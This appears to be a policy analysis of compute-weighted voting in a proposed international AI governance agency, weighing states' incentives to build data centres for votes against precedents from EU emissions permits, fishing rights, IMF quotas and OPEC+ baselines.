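Most states and companies that can afford to build compute already want to. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine large American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary servers, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

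An American vote subsidy would be small compared with these sums. The United States already has about three-quarters of the world's compute, so building more would add little to its share of the vote. Even if V were 8% of K, the implied subsidy would be 2%, and at V = 2.5% of K it would be about 0.6%. A 0.6% subsidy on the four companies' 2026 spending is about $4.5 billion, less than half the $10 billion gap between the low and high ends of Meta's forecast for its own spending.

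*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, provides the best benchmarks for smaller holders. Its financial model estimates the twelve-year value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. In the United States, the data centre is worth about $10 billion. A one-year delay would reduce that value by $550 million, a doubling of electricity prices by $441 million, and the loss of typical state tax breaks by $338 million. A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it, would reduce it by $172 million. The paper warns that the model relies on contestable assumptions and public data, so the ranking of these effects is more reliable than the exact amounts.

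In the same model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, which implies total revenue of about $17 billion and costs of about $7 billion. An implied subsidy of 2.4% on those costs would be worth at most $170 million, about as much as the tariff, and is unlikely to decide whether anyone builds. At 7.6%, the subsidy would be worth about $530 million, nearly as much as getting the site running a year sooner, and could affect the choice of country. Demand would still matter more, because a few percent more revenue would outweigh even the larger subsidy.

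Phillips-Robins and colleagues give several other reasons for governments to want data centres on their soil. A state with its own compute can run military AI without depending on a foreign supplier who might cut it off in a crisis. It can tax the operators, which may become important if AI moves income from workers to companies. It also gains influence over AI rules, even without formal votes, because it can regulate and inspect the data centres it hosts. Even a single-digit percentage of world compute might give a state leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch those chips off. Compute would therefore bring influence even under one vote per state, and compute-weighted voting would add only the influence that formal votes give beyond this.

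The strongest argument against this reassurance is that a government pays only to attract the companies, not for the chips. Companies care most about speed, so a faster permit or grid connection can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to them while costing the treasury very little. If India could open data centres a year sooner, it would move from fifth to second place among the ten countries in the Carnegie model. A government that values votes only slightly might still change its planning rules to get them, though it would already have good reasons to do so.

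Chip supply limits how much building for votes can add to the world's total compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that AI chips need) and advanced packaging (the late manufacturing stage that joins this memory to the processor). Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Epoch AI found that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May. While supply is this tight, a state that builds for votes mostly takes chips that would have gone elsewhere. Over several years, higher demand would also lead manufacturers to build more factories, which would raise the total.

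### Where votes could change a decision

Compute is distributed even more unevenly in reality than in the four-state example. In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's most advanced AI compute, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. With these shares, the United States could pass anything alone under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. To end its control, other states would have to add compute equal to an eighth of the world's stock under the two-thirds rule, or half under a simple majority. No single country outside the United States could do either soon. Below an 85% threshold, therefore, almost every state has only a weak motive to build compute for votes.

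Under an 85% rule, the incentive to build would be strong for China, which is one point short of a veto. If nobody else built, China could get one by adding compute equal to about 1.2% of the world's current stock, or 240,000 H100-equivalents. The chips would cost about $7.5 billion at 2025 prices. China has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, so it could afford them. The estimates of national shares are uncertain by more than a point, so the US and Chinese governments would fight hard over every data centre in the count.

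China would struggle to get the chips. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. With the rest of the world tripling its compute each year, China would have to slightly more than triple its own. American export controls would then determine whether China had a veto in the agency. China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that gave the United States that control, so the problem is as much about participation as about incentives to build.

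The United Arab Emirates and similar states have cheap energy and public money, can build quickly, and compete for data centres that American companies might put in any of several places. In the Carnegie model, the Emirates have an advantage of only about 3.5% over the United States, before allowing for the war with Iran. A subsidy of two or three percent could move a site between countries this closely matched. Because these states have small vote shares, each unit of compute they add would earn them close to the maximum gain in votes. But a few extra points would rarely let them decide a vote, unless they voted as a bloc or a threshold was near.

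States with hardly any compute are unlikely to build more just to gain votes. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI data centre in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote. The vote share such a state could gain by buying compute would shrink by about two-thirds a year unless it kept buying. If its government expects the treaty to freeze votes at some date, it has more reason to build beforehand, because the votes would then last.

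### Counting by host or by owner

Compute-weighted voting rewards whatever behaviour the treaty counts. If the treaty assigns votes to the country where the chips are located, governments will compete to host data centres. Suppose one of A's companies moves 5 units of planned compute from A to D. D's vote share rises from 5% to 10% and A's falls from 60% to 55%, but the world total stays at 100, so the agency has no more compute to watch than before.

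When the total is fixed, each unit that a state attracts from abroad earns it a full percentage point of the vote, whatever the state's size. A gains 1 point instead of 0.4, so a large holder gains much more by attracting existing units than by building new ones. It also loses share faster when its own units move abroad than when others build. Under a simple majority, A keeps sole control until others have built 20 new units, but it loses that control if 10 of its own units move abroad. A government in A's position would have a reason to stop its companies from building in allied countries, even where electricity is cheaper and permits are faster.

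One large site can substantially change how votes are distributed. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 2.5% of all the compute that chipmakers had sold. This appears to be more than all of Europe's publicly reported large AI data centres combined. If Amazon had built it in France, the European Union's votes would have gone up by more than half, even though the chips would have the same owner and customer.

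Counting compute by owner would make its location irrelevant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each chip to the company that owns it, even when another company rents it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Including other American owners would raise the national total. The American share is large whether compute is counted by owner or by location, but the two measures come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't show how much American-owned compute is abroad.

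An owner-based rule would give the Emirates no votes for hosting an American data centre, so votes would give them no reason to subsidise one. It would reward them for buying chips or companies that own chips. If a company in B took over one in C with 10 units, B's share would rise from 20% to 30% even if no one installed new chips. Governments might also press companies to move their headquarters, or set up holding companies to own chips that others use. Tax authorities already find it hard to determine where a multinational company belongs.

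Many data centres have no single owner. Epoch AI notes that outside investors co-own some of the sites it credits to technology companies, and will co-own Hyperion, a large data centre that Meta is planning. If a Gulf investment fund owned half of an American site, the treaty's drafters would have to decide whether the fund's government got half the site's votes. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its figures for China, would also be hard to count, because their owners would have to admit to smuggling to claim votes for them.

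Votes would be least stable if they were allocated by who uses the compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Both companies are American, but a similar contract between companies in different countries would move about 1.5% of the votes when it was signed and move them back when it ended. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, so counting by user would give China votes for chips that its inspectors could never visit.

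Host-based counting best fits an agency that limits training runs, because the host government is the one that can let inspectors in, cut off the power and enforce a penalty. It also gives the United States a reason to keep data centres at home and every other state a reason to lure them away. This competition would affect where compute is located more than how much exists, at least while chips are scarce. A treaty could reduce the competition by splitting the votes for a foreign-owned site between host and owner, so that moving 5 units from A to D would shift 2.5 points instead of 5.

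## Check what firms did when past emissions or catches earned future rights

No government has yet been able to gain votes in an AI agency by building data centres, so nobody can check the estimated subsidies against what states did. Firms have faced a similar incentive for decades. When governments limit pollution or fishing, they usually give firms the first rights for free, in proportion to each firm's past emissions or catch. Economists call this grandfathering. A firm that expects grandfathering can earn more rights later by emitting or catching more now, just as a state could earn more votes under compute-weighted voting by building data centres.

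### How free permits came to reward emissions

The EU's Emissions Trading System began in January 2005 and covered about half of the EU's carbon dioxide emissions, mostly from power stations and the rest from heavy industry such as cement, metals and paper. Each plant must hand in one permit for every tonne it emits in a year, and firms can buy and sell permits. Governments had to give away at least 95% of the permits in the first period, 2005 to 2007, and at least 90% in the second, 2008 to 2012.

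Free permits preserve the incentive to cut emissions only if the number a plant receives doesn't depend on what it emits now. A power station that receives 100 free permits and emits 90 tonnes can sell the other ten, so emitting one more tonne costs it the price of a permit, just as if it had bought them all. Most American programmes for pollutants other than carbon dioxide met that condition by fixing each plant's allocation from a historical baseline for up to thirty years. European governments allocated permits for three years and then for five, and firms could expect the next round to take account of their more recent emissions.

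Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005), in *Impact of the Allowance Allocation on Prices and Efficiency*, call this "updating" and write the true cost of emitting a tonne as

c = p − u × β × p′

p is today's permit price, and p′ is the price in the next period. u is the fraction of a permit that the firm expects to get back free for each tonne it emits today, and β is the discount factor. If permits cost €20 in both periods, u is 0.5 and β is 0.6, the net cost of emitting a tonne is €14.

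The cost can even be negative. In 2004 the system hadn't started, so p was zero, but a company could suspect that its 2004 emissions would count towards its permits for 2008. Neuhoff and colleagues suppose that it saw a 50% chance that they would, expected 0.7 permits per tonne if they did, and forecast a permit price of €20. After five years' discounting, each tonne emitted in 2004 was worth about €4.10 to the company, which it could gain by running its coal plants more and its gas plants less. The inputs are illustrative, and the paper doesn't measure whether any company did this.

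An agency that gives votes for compute but sets no limit on chips would put its members permanently in the position of those companies in 2004. Members would pay nothing for the right to hold another chip and would receive votes for holding it.

### The clinker plants of 2012

*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) measured what firms did under a later version of the EU rules. The study covered 246 plants that make clinker, which is ground and blended into cement. Making clinker causes most of the cement industry's emissions.

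From 2013, a clinker plant's free permits depended on its past output. The EU took the plant's median annual output for 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher, and granted roughly 0.72 permits per tonne. But demand for cement had collapsed after the financial crisis, by half or more in several countries. Many plants would have received far more permits than they could use, so the EU added thresholds. A plant kept its full allocation if its output in the previous year was at least 50% of the historical level. Below 50% it lost half its permits, below 25% three-quarters, and below 10% all of them. The EU first applied these thresholds to output in 2012.

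A clinker plant with a historical output of 1 million tonnes might now have local demand for only 400,000. If it makes 100,000 tonnes more than it can sell locally, it reaches 50% of its historical output and keeps permits worth €2.9 million at the 2012 price of about €8 each. Making the extra clinker emits 80,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which requires €0.64 million of permits, so the plant gains €2.26 million, or about €23 per extra tonne. It still has to get rid of the clinker, but shipping a tonne from Alexandria to Rotterdam cost only about €20.

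Under a linear rule, with permits in direct proportion to current output, the same plant would gain nothing by producing more, because each extra tonne of clinker would earn it 0.72 permits and use up 0.8. Under the threshold rule, the tonne that takes the plant to 50% of its historical output earns it the permits for half of that output. A plant that is 100,000 tonnes short of the threshold and makes up the gap therefore earns five times as many permits per extra tonne as it would under the linear rule, and one that is 10,000 tonnes short earns fifty times as many.

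Plants don't publish their output, so Branger and colleagues inferred it from their reported emissions. They then estimated how much each plant would have made in 2012 without the thresholds, using national demand for cement, GDP and features of the plant such as its size and whether it was on the coast. The plants made 133.8 million tonnes, against an estimated 127.4 million without the thresholds. The excess was 6.4 million tonnes, or 5% of EU output, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 10.2 million. The extra output added 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the industry's emissions.

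Nearly all the gaming took place where demand was weak. In countries where cement consumption had fallen by more than 30% since 2007, plants made 15% more clinker than they otherwise would have. The figure was 28% in Spain and 56% in Greece. The thresholds should have reduced the free permits of 50 plants in these countries, but only 20 lost any. In the rest of the EU, most plants were already safely above 50%, and the study found no clear excess.

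Companies disposed of the clinker in several ways. The weak-demand countries' net exports of clinker rose from 1.9 million tonnes in 2011 to 6.2 million in 2012, much of it going to Latin America and Africa. In the model, the thresholds account for only 1.6 million tonnes of those exports. Some companies put more clinker into their cement in place of cheaper ingredients such as slag. Others moved production between their own plants. One Greek company raised one plant from 34% to 49% of its historical emissions, enough to clear the output threshold, while cutting a second from 77% to 66% and stopping a third. In interviews for an earlier study, cement executives confirmed that they did this.

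The table compares how many free permits the plants received for 2013 with how many Branger and colleagues estimate the plants would have received under other rules.

| Rule | Free permits (millions) | Cut compared with no thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Past output only, no thresholds | 144.5 | – |
| Thresholds, if no plant had gamed them | 123.2 | 15% |
| Thresholds, as plants responded | 138.1 | 4% |
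| Linear rule | 98.2 | 32% |

Gaming undid more than two-thirds of the saving that the thresholds should have brought. According to Branger and colleagues, the thresholds cut free permits by 4%, whereas a linear rule would have cut them by 32%.

The 32% is less certain than the evidence of gaming. It rests on the assumption that plants would have made the same amount of clinker under a linear rule as under no thresholds at all. Standard economic theory predicts that they would have made more, since each tonne would have earned permits, and so would have kept more permits. The 32% also comes from a year of collapsed demand, when cutting permits in line with output saves the most. But the permit price was low in 2012, and a higher price would have made gaming more profitable.

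The clinker plants are most informative about states near a voting threshold. Under compute-weighted voting, votes rise in proportion to compute, but power over decisions rises in steps. With 14% of the world's compute under an 85% rule, China would be just short of a veto, like a plant just short of the 50% mark. A state far from any threshold is more like the plants in countries with healthy demand, which hardly reacted. The rewards also differ in size. The gain of €23 a tonne exceeded the cost of a long sea voyage, whereas D's average implied subsidy is probably below 2.4% of the cost of its compute. Only the 60% that C could recover by crossing the veto line is comparable.

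A drafter should therefore avoid adding thresholds. Suppose the treaty gave a council seat to every state with at least 5% of the members' compute. D holds exactly 5%, so it would lose its seat as soon as anyone else added a unit, and would have a strong reason to match every purchase. Using several smaller thresholds may not solve the problem. Branger and colleagues considered thresholds at 50%, 60% and 70% and warned that these could lead more plants to aim for the next one up. For the years after 2020, the EU adopted adjustments that follow each plant's recent output more closely.

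### Racing before the rule exists

The clinker companies were responding to a rule already in force. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, ask what firms do when they merely expect a rule. In their model there are two periods. In the first, nothing limits emissions. In the second, a permit market arrives with probability ω, and each firm receives free permits worth

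A = F + θe

where e is what the firm emitted in the first period. F is a fixed sum that every firm gets, and θ is the value of the permits it earns for each unit of past emissions. Ordinary grandfathering has a positive θ and no F. If every firm receives the same number of permits, θ is zero.

In the first period, the firm chooses e to maximise its profit π plus the expected value of its future permits, δω(F + θe), where δ discounts the future. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

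∂π/∂e = −δωθ

If there is no chance of a market, the right-hand side is zero, and the firm emits until one more unit would add nothing to its profit. If a market is possible and θ is positive, the firm emits more, until the last unit loses it δωθ, because the permits it expects to earn make up for that loss. Suppose θ is $10 and δ is 0.9. If the market has a 50% chance of arriving, the firm will accept a loss of up to $4.50 on its last unit of emissions. If the chance is 10%, it will accept only 90 cents.

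F doesn't appear in the condition, because a firm gets that sum however much it emits. The equivalent in a voting rule is basic votes, which create no reason to build and weaken the incentive only by leaving fewer votes to be divided by compute. (A negative θ would reward firms for emitting less, which is the idea behind reverse grandfathering.)

Because compute-weighted voting is still only an idea, the probability ω matters a great deal. If a government in D's position thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of such a rule and discounts the future reward by a tenth, an implied subsidy of 2.4% shrinks to about 0.2%, which would change few governments' plans. But ω would rise quickly once negotiators circulated a draft proposing compute-weighted votes, and the wait for the reward would shorten. The incentive to build would be strongest just before the treaty took effect, unless votes depended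 on compute figures from a date already past.

The model also implies that an expected rule can do harm even if it is never adopted. If governments negotiated for five years over an agency with compute-weighted votes and then gave up, any compute that states had built to gain votes would remain, with no agency to oversee it.

Some real cases loosely fit the prediction. Costello and Grainger point out that the EU announced its emissions trading system in 2001 and then counted firms' emissions from 2001 to 2004 towards their first permits, which may have led firms to emit more in those years. They don't measure this effect. They also cite a study which found that fishing more than doubled in an area after its government announced that it would become a marine reserve. The boats were clearly reacting to a future rule, but they were fishing there while they still could, and their catches earned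 them no rights. A closer parallel to that case is a state that rushes to build compute before a ceiling takes effect.

To estimate how large the effect of grandfathering could be, Costello and Grainger simulated a market in fishing rights on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control. They used 2018 satellite tracking data on 4,898 fishing vessels and inferred each vessel's productivity from its estimated catch. In the simulation, a vessel that expects grandfathering catches an amount proportional to p + δθ, where p is the price of fish and δθ is the expected reward per tonne, so the reward has the same effect as a higher price. With p at $1,500 a tonne, θ at $500 and δ at 0.9, vessels catch 30% more from any given stock of fish than they would without grandfathering.

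The stock then shrinks, and in the long run the vessels catch less than before. Compared with having no rule and expecting none, ordinary grandfathering reduces the fish stock by 45%, the yearly catch by 28% and welfare (the fishing fleet's profits) by 50%. These figures come from the February 2022 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. A seminar abstract for another version by Costello and Grainger reports the same falls in welfare and fish stocks using 4,039 vessels.

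These results come from a simulation. The high seas have no such market, and no vessel in the data is known to have fished more to earn rights. Costello and Grainger calculated the vessels' productivity by assuming that their model was right and that nobody in 2018 expected a market, so the data can't test the model. They also set ω at 1, which means every captain is certain the market will come. If captains thought the chance was even, the first increase in the catch would be 15% instead of 30%.

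The largest losses in the simulation also have no close counterpart in compute. They arise because the vessels share one stock of fish, so each tonne that one vessel takes leaves fewer fish to breed. A chip that D buys doesn't make A's chips slower. The first response, in which a firm does more of what earns it rights, does carry over, and it is proportional to the reward. In the fishing model, a reward worth a third of the price raises the catch from a given stock by nearly a third. By the same arithmetic, a reward worth 2.4% of the price would raise it by about 2%.

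### What a fixed cap changes

Updating the base year for free permits doesn't always raise emissions, and it need not be inefficient. The Statistics Norway discussion paper *Emissions trading with updated grandfathering* restates a 2005 result by Böhringer and Lange that the best possible outcome is still achievable with a moving base year if the trading system is closed and the number of firms is fixed.

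A rise in the permit price makes this possible. Suppose permits cost €20 when current emissions earn nothing. The government then announces that each firm will get free permits in the next round for half of its current emissions. Emitting now seems cheaper, so every firm wants more permits, but the total is fixed and they can only bid up the price. Neuhoff and colleagues show that if prices rise over time at the rate firms use to discount the future, the price settles at 1/(1 − u) times its old level, where u is the share of emissions that earns free permits. If u is a half, a firm pays €40 to emit a tonne and expects future permits worth €20 today. Its net cost is still €20, so it emits as much as it would have without updating.

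The result depends on the cap staying fixed. EU firms could also use credits from outside the system, and they would use more of them at a higher permit price. Neuhoff and colleagues find that total emissions then rise. They add that high prices may influence political negotiations over the next cap. Even under a fixed cap, distortions occur if firms that trade permits face different updating rules, because a permit is worth more to firms with the more generous rule.

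This last condition explains how the clinker thresholds could cause harm inside a capped system. While the EU's cap is binding, extra emissions from cement leave fewer permits for everybody else, and total emissions don't change. But a plant at 45% of its historical output could earn a large reward by making more clinker, while a plant at 80% could earn none. Spanish and Greek kilns therefore made clinker for distant markets that they would not otherwise have supplied.

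The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a treaty limits the world to the 100 units that A, B, C and D hold, and lets them trade the right to hold a unit. D can then get another unit only from one of the others. Because the total stays at 100, each unit a state buys adds a full percentage point to its share of the vote, as a unit attracted from abroad does. If all four states value votes equally, each will pay the same amount more for a unit. The price of the right to hold one rises by that amount, and nobody has a reason to trade. If full control of the agency is worth 5% of the cost of the world's compute, and a unit costs $10 billion, the price would rise by $500 million.

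A state that values votes more than the others do, for instance because it is just short of a veto, will outbid them for some units. This changes who can block decisions, which may be serious, but it doesn't increase the world's total compute. If the treaty instead set a fixed quota for each state and banned trade, a state already at its quota couldn't gain votes by building more compute.

Without a binding limit, members seeking votes can raise total compute. For example, D's 5 extra units could lead the others to add 95 to restore their shares. An agency that only limits training runs, or only sets safety standards, has no cap on chips to prevent this.

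A limit on compute would also have to be closed in Böhringer and Lange's sense. If B stayed outside the treaty and the ceiling covered only members, C could buy chips that would otherwise have gone to B and house them in new data centres abroad, perhaps through a company that the agency failed to trace to C. Smuggling would have a similar effect if the treaty counted compute by owner and a state could later pass off smuggled chips as legal.

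The more serious difficulty is that the largest holders may control the ceiling, as they may control a cap on training runs. In the EU, firms that wanted more permits had to lobby governments for them. But if A can raise the ceiling by a simple majority, the ceiling isn't fixed in the sense the result requires, and the higher price of chips gives A another reason to raise it. A drafter who relies on the ceiling to answer the objection should write its level into the treaty, or require more votes to raise it than the largest holder could assemble with one or two partners.

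### Permits have a price and votes do not

In 2012, a cement executive could look up the price of a permit for the following year, which averaged €7.95, and work out whether a threshold was worth reaching. A vote in an international agency has no such price. Estimates of what control of the agency is worth, based on payments to UN Security Council members, differ fifty-fold. A finance ministry is likely to be more cautious about such an uncertain reward than a cement company was about permits it could sell.

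The permits also went to the company that made the clinker, whereas votes would go to a government rather than to the company that builds the data centre. That company would respond only if its government passed on some of the votes' value, and governments differ in how readily they do that. Both differences suggest that states would respond less to votes than the clinker plants did to permits.

However, a market price also stops firms from paying too much. No company would spend €10 to earn a permit that it could buy for €8. A government has no market price for votes to guide it, and it might spend far more on them than they turn out to be worth, especially if it sees a rival doing the same.

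Trade also corrects a poor first allocation of permits in a way it can't for votes. A plant with more permits than it needs sells them to one that needs them, and each permit covers only one tonne. States can exchange favours for votes, as they do at the Security Council, but they can't sell their vote shares outright. Unless the treaty requires the shares to be recalculated, a state that gained votes by building early can use them in every later decision, including decisions on how much compute other states may have.

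## Check what states did when formulas set IMF quotas and oil output

Governments may respond to a formula differently from cement companies, which answer to shareholders. The IMF and OPEC+ both have formulas that reward governments for building up what the formula measures. At the IMF, holding more foreign reserves raises the share of quota, and so of votes, that the formula calculates for a member. OPEC+, the group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Russia, agreed in November 2025 to base its members' output limits on how much oil each could pump. Both organisations also have a reason to discourage what they reward. Some IMF directors worry about countries that accumulate too many reserves, and OPEC+ exists largely to keep oil off the market.

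### The IMF's quota formula

The IMF expresses each member's quota in special drawing rights (SDRs), its unit of account. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, on top of its basic votes. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review* (2012), a staff paper for the Fund's Executive Board, sets out the formula that members agreed in 2008:

CQS = (0.5Y + 0.3O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^k

CQS is the calculated quota share. Each variable is the member's percentage of the world total. Y is GDP, averaged over three years. O is openness, the money that flows in and out through trade, income and transfers. V is variability, how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows swing around their trend. R is official reserves (the foreign currency, gold and claims on the Fund that a country's authorities hold), averaged over twelve months. The exponent k is 0.95, which slightly reduces the largest shares.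 The Fund then rescales the results to add up to 100.

A government can't buy GDP, and it wants growth regardless of the formula. Variability has three times the weight of reserves and gives a higher share to a country whose foreign income is less stable, but no government is likely to unsettle its own economy to gain IMF votes. Reserves are the closest variable in the formula to compute because they are the only one that a finance ministry can increase by deciding to.

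### What ten points of the world's reserves earn

A state that raises its share of world reserves by ten percentage points raises its calculated share by half a point before compression, because the formula gives reserves a weight of 0.05. To go from 10% to 20% of world reserves, it would have to buy an amount equal to 12.5% of all existing reserves, since its purchases also enlarge the total. World reserves were roughly $10 trillion when the IMF's staff wrote, so it would have to buy about $1.25 trillion. The state would still own that money, but reserves usually earn less than a government pays to borrow. If the difference is 2% a year, the half point costs about $25 billion a year.

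The state would not receive the full half point either, because the formula only guides the negotiations in which members set actual quotas. In 2010 they agreed to double total quotas and distributed 60% of the increase by the formula. Since the increase made up half of the new total, the formula directly determined 30% of each member's new share. Half a point of calculated share therefore added about 0.15 points of actual quota share, or slightly more, because the formula also played a small part in distributing the rest. Under compute-weighted voting, ten more points of the world's compute would add ten points of the vote, more than sixty times as much.

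Members have not realigned their quota shares since the 2010 agreement. In 2023 they approved a 50% increase in proportion to existing quotas, which leaves every share unchanged. A state that bought reserves in 2011 to raise its share would have paid to hold them for fifteen years without gaining any quota share. The 2010 agreement had itself departed from the formula, giving China 6.4% of quotas and the United States 17.4%, whereas the staff's calculations with data up to 2009 gave them 8.6% and 16.1%.

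The staff paper names no state that built up reserves to gain quota. China held about 29% of the world's reserves, far more than any other country, but dropping reserves from the formula would have cut its calculated share by only 0.9 percentage points. China is unlikely to have accumulated trillions of dollars for so small a gain. The usual explanations are more convincing: countries hold reserves as insurance in case foreign lenders suddenly pull out, or acquire them while holding down their exchange rates.

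This is weak evidence about compute. The staff weren't looking for such behaviour, and a finance ministry that engaged in it would be unlikely to disclose it. The reward was also so small and uncertain that we would expect to find almost no such behaviour even if governments respond readily to incentives. The IMF's experience therefore supports giving a purchasable asset a small weight, but it can't show that a weight of 100% would be harmless.

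### Why the cap on reserves failed

Before the 2008 reform, the IMF's directors, who represent its members, disagreed about whether the quota formula should count reserves. Many wanted to keep reserves in the formula as a sign that a country could afford to contribute to the Fund. Others thought reserves had become less relevant and that counting them might encourage countries to hold too many. A country that builds reserves by buying foreign currency on a large scale tends to keep its own currency cheap, which boosts its exports at the expense of its trading partners.

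One proposal would have capped the reserves that count toward a country's quota at an adequate level. It stalled because nobody could say what level was adequate. The directors kept reserves in the formula but gave them a relatively small weight.

The staff returned to the question in 2012, after the Fund had done more research on reserve adequacy, and found no firmer basis for a cap. The simple tests of adequacy often give different answers. Suppose a country imports $10 billion of goods a month, owes foreigners $60 billion within the year and has a money supply of $500 billion. Its reserves should be $30 billion by the common rule of covering three months of imports, $60 billion by the rule of covering all short-term debt, and $100 billion by the rule of holding 20% of the money supply. If the country holds $80 billion, it has too much by the first two tests and too little by the third.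 The staff concluded that no single measure suits every country. Tests based on capital flows are more relevant to emerging markets, and tests based on trade are more relevant to poor countries. More elaborate models depend heavily on assumptions about the costs and benefits of holding reserves.

A treaty that denied votes for "excess" compute would run into the same difficulty. C could defend a new data centre by pointing to its population, its hospitals or its army, and the agency would have no agreed standard for judging it excessive. A cap on each state's vote share avoids this problem because the agency doesn't need to decide how much compute a state should have.

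The 5% weight partly served the cap's purpose. It limits how much any reserves, excessive or not, can add to a member's calculated quota, and the directors could agree on it without defining excess. But a low weight is a drawback if members chose the variable for a good reason. Those who want A's votes to reflect its compute, so that A will join the agency, would get much less of what they want if compute had a weight of only 5%.

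### Arguing over the formula and lending to the Fund

Members can gain much more quota by changing the formula than by changing their reserves. According to IMF staff, a formula based on GDP alone would raise the calculated share of the United States from 16.1% to 20.9%. The combined share of the smaller advanced economies would fall from 15.9% to 11.8%, because many of them trade heavily for their size and gain from the openness variable. A formula that gave reserves a weight of 27.5% and GDP the rest would raise the share of emerging and developing countries from 42.5% to 51%. Each of these changes would shift shares by more than a trillion dollars of extra reserves would, and requires only diplomatic effort.

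Members therefore argue over what the formula should include. In 2011 some directors wanted GDP alone, some wanted more weight for financial openness, and others wanted credit for lending to the Fund. The secretariat of the G24, a group of developing countries, complained that the measures of openness and variability made some rich countries look under-represented. Outsiders have also proposed changes, including cutting members' votes for their carbon emissions. All this is a response to the formula, but it involves no building, so it shouldn't count as evidence that states build things to gain votes.

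Many of the IMF's disputes are about how to count, and a compute rule would cause similar ones. The quota formula's openness variable uses the gross value of trade, so a component that crosses three borders is counted three times, which favours countries in the middle of supply chains. Measures of financial openness have a similar flaw. Luxembourg and other financial centres hold enormous foreign assets and liabilities, but much of that money belongs to foreigners and only passes through. IMF staff doubted that such holdings should count towards quotas. But adjusting the data country by country would revive a practice that members had found arbitrary and controversial, and that the Fund gave up in 2008.

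A state that hosts data centres for foreign customers is in Luxembourg's position. If votes follow location, its competitors will ask the agency to leave those chips out, and states will have a small negotiation over votes for each exception. Some states could easily gain more votes from the rule for converting old and new chips into a common unit than from a year of construction.

Members have also gained quota by lending to the Fund. IMF staff list several increases that the Fund granted outside the formula, mainly to recognise generous contributions. They include increases for Italy in 1964, Saudi Arabia in 1981 and Japan in the 1990 review. Rewarding loans differs from rewarding reserves, because a loan gives the Fund money that it can lend to others, while reserves stay under the control of the country that holds them.

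Reserves were a poor guide to who contributed. The table compares four members' shares of world reserves with their shares of the credit lines for a large emergency lending pool and of the money used to subsidise loans to poor countries.

| Member | World reserves | Emergency credit lines | Subsidies for loans to poor countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29.3% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 13.7% | 18.5% | 16.7% |
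| United States | 1.4% | 15.5% | 9.3% |
| United Kingdom | 0.7% | 5.2% | 11.0% |

For most members, the staff found no clear relationship between reserves and contributions, although countries that contributed well above their quota share mostly had large reserves. The staff considered replacing reserves with a measure of actual contributions, as the World Bank did when it based a fifth of its 2010 realignment on past and promised gifts to its fund for the poorest countries. But contributions to the IMF were hard to add together because loans earn interest and are repaid, while subsidies do neither. A formula that gave more weight to one might discourage members from giving the other.

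An AI agency could likewise give members votes for compute they hand over to it, which it could use, for example, to test models or to supply states without chips. Those votes would still give states a reason to buy chips, but the agency would end up controlling them. The agency would face a simpler version of the IMF's difficulty, because members would contribute hours on chips whose speed inspectors can measure.

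### How OPEC+ planned to reward capacity

OPEC+ controls its members' output by giving each one a baseline and setting production targets below it. Members had negotiated these baselines, which matched their actual capacity poorly. According to OPEC+ sources quoted by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had increased its capacity and wanted higher targets, while capacity in several African countries had declined. Some members found it politically difficult to accept a lower figure. Angola left OPEC in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had requested. In October 2025, 12 of the 18 members with targets were producing less than their targets allowed.

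On 30 November 2025, ministers approved a mechanism to replace this bargaining with an annual audit, according to Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025). The audit would establish each member's "maximum sustainable production capacity", which would set its baseline for 2027. Capacity here means the average number of barrels a day that a country could reach within 90 days and then sustain for a full year, allowing for planned maintenance. The first assessments would run from January to September 2026, and the process would restart each March.

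No auditor was acceptable to every OPEC+ member. OPEC+ planned to have DeGolyer and MacNaughton, a petroleum consultancy in Dallas, audit the capacity of 19 of its 22 members. Russia, Venezuela and Iran were under American sanctions and objected to an American firm. OPEC+ expected to appoint an Indian company for Russia and Venezuela. Iran chose to have its capacity inferred from estimates of its August to October 2026 output by the outside sources that OPEC already uses. Iran therefore knew eight months in advance when extra output would raise its baseline, but the war with the United States makes it impossible to tell whether it would have used the opportunity.

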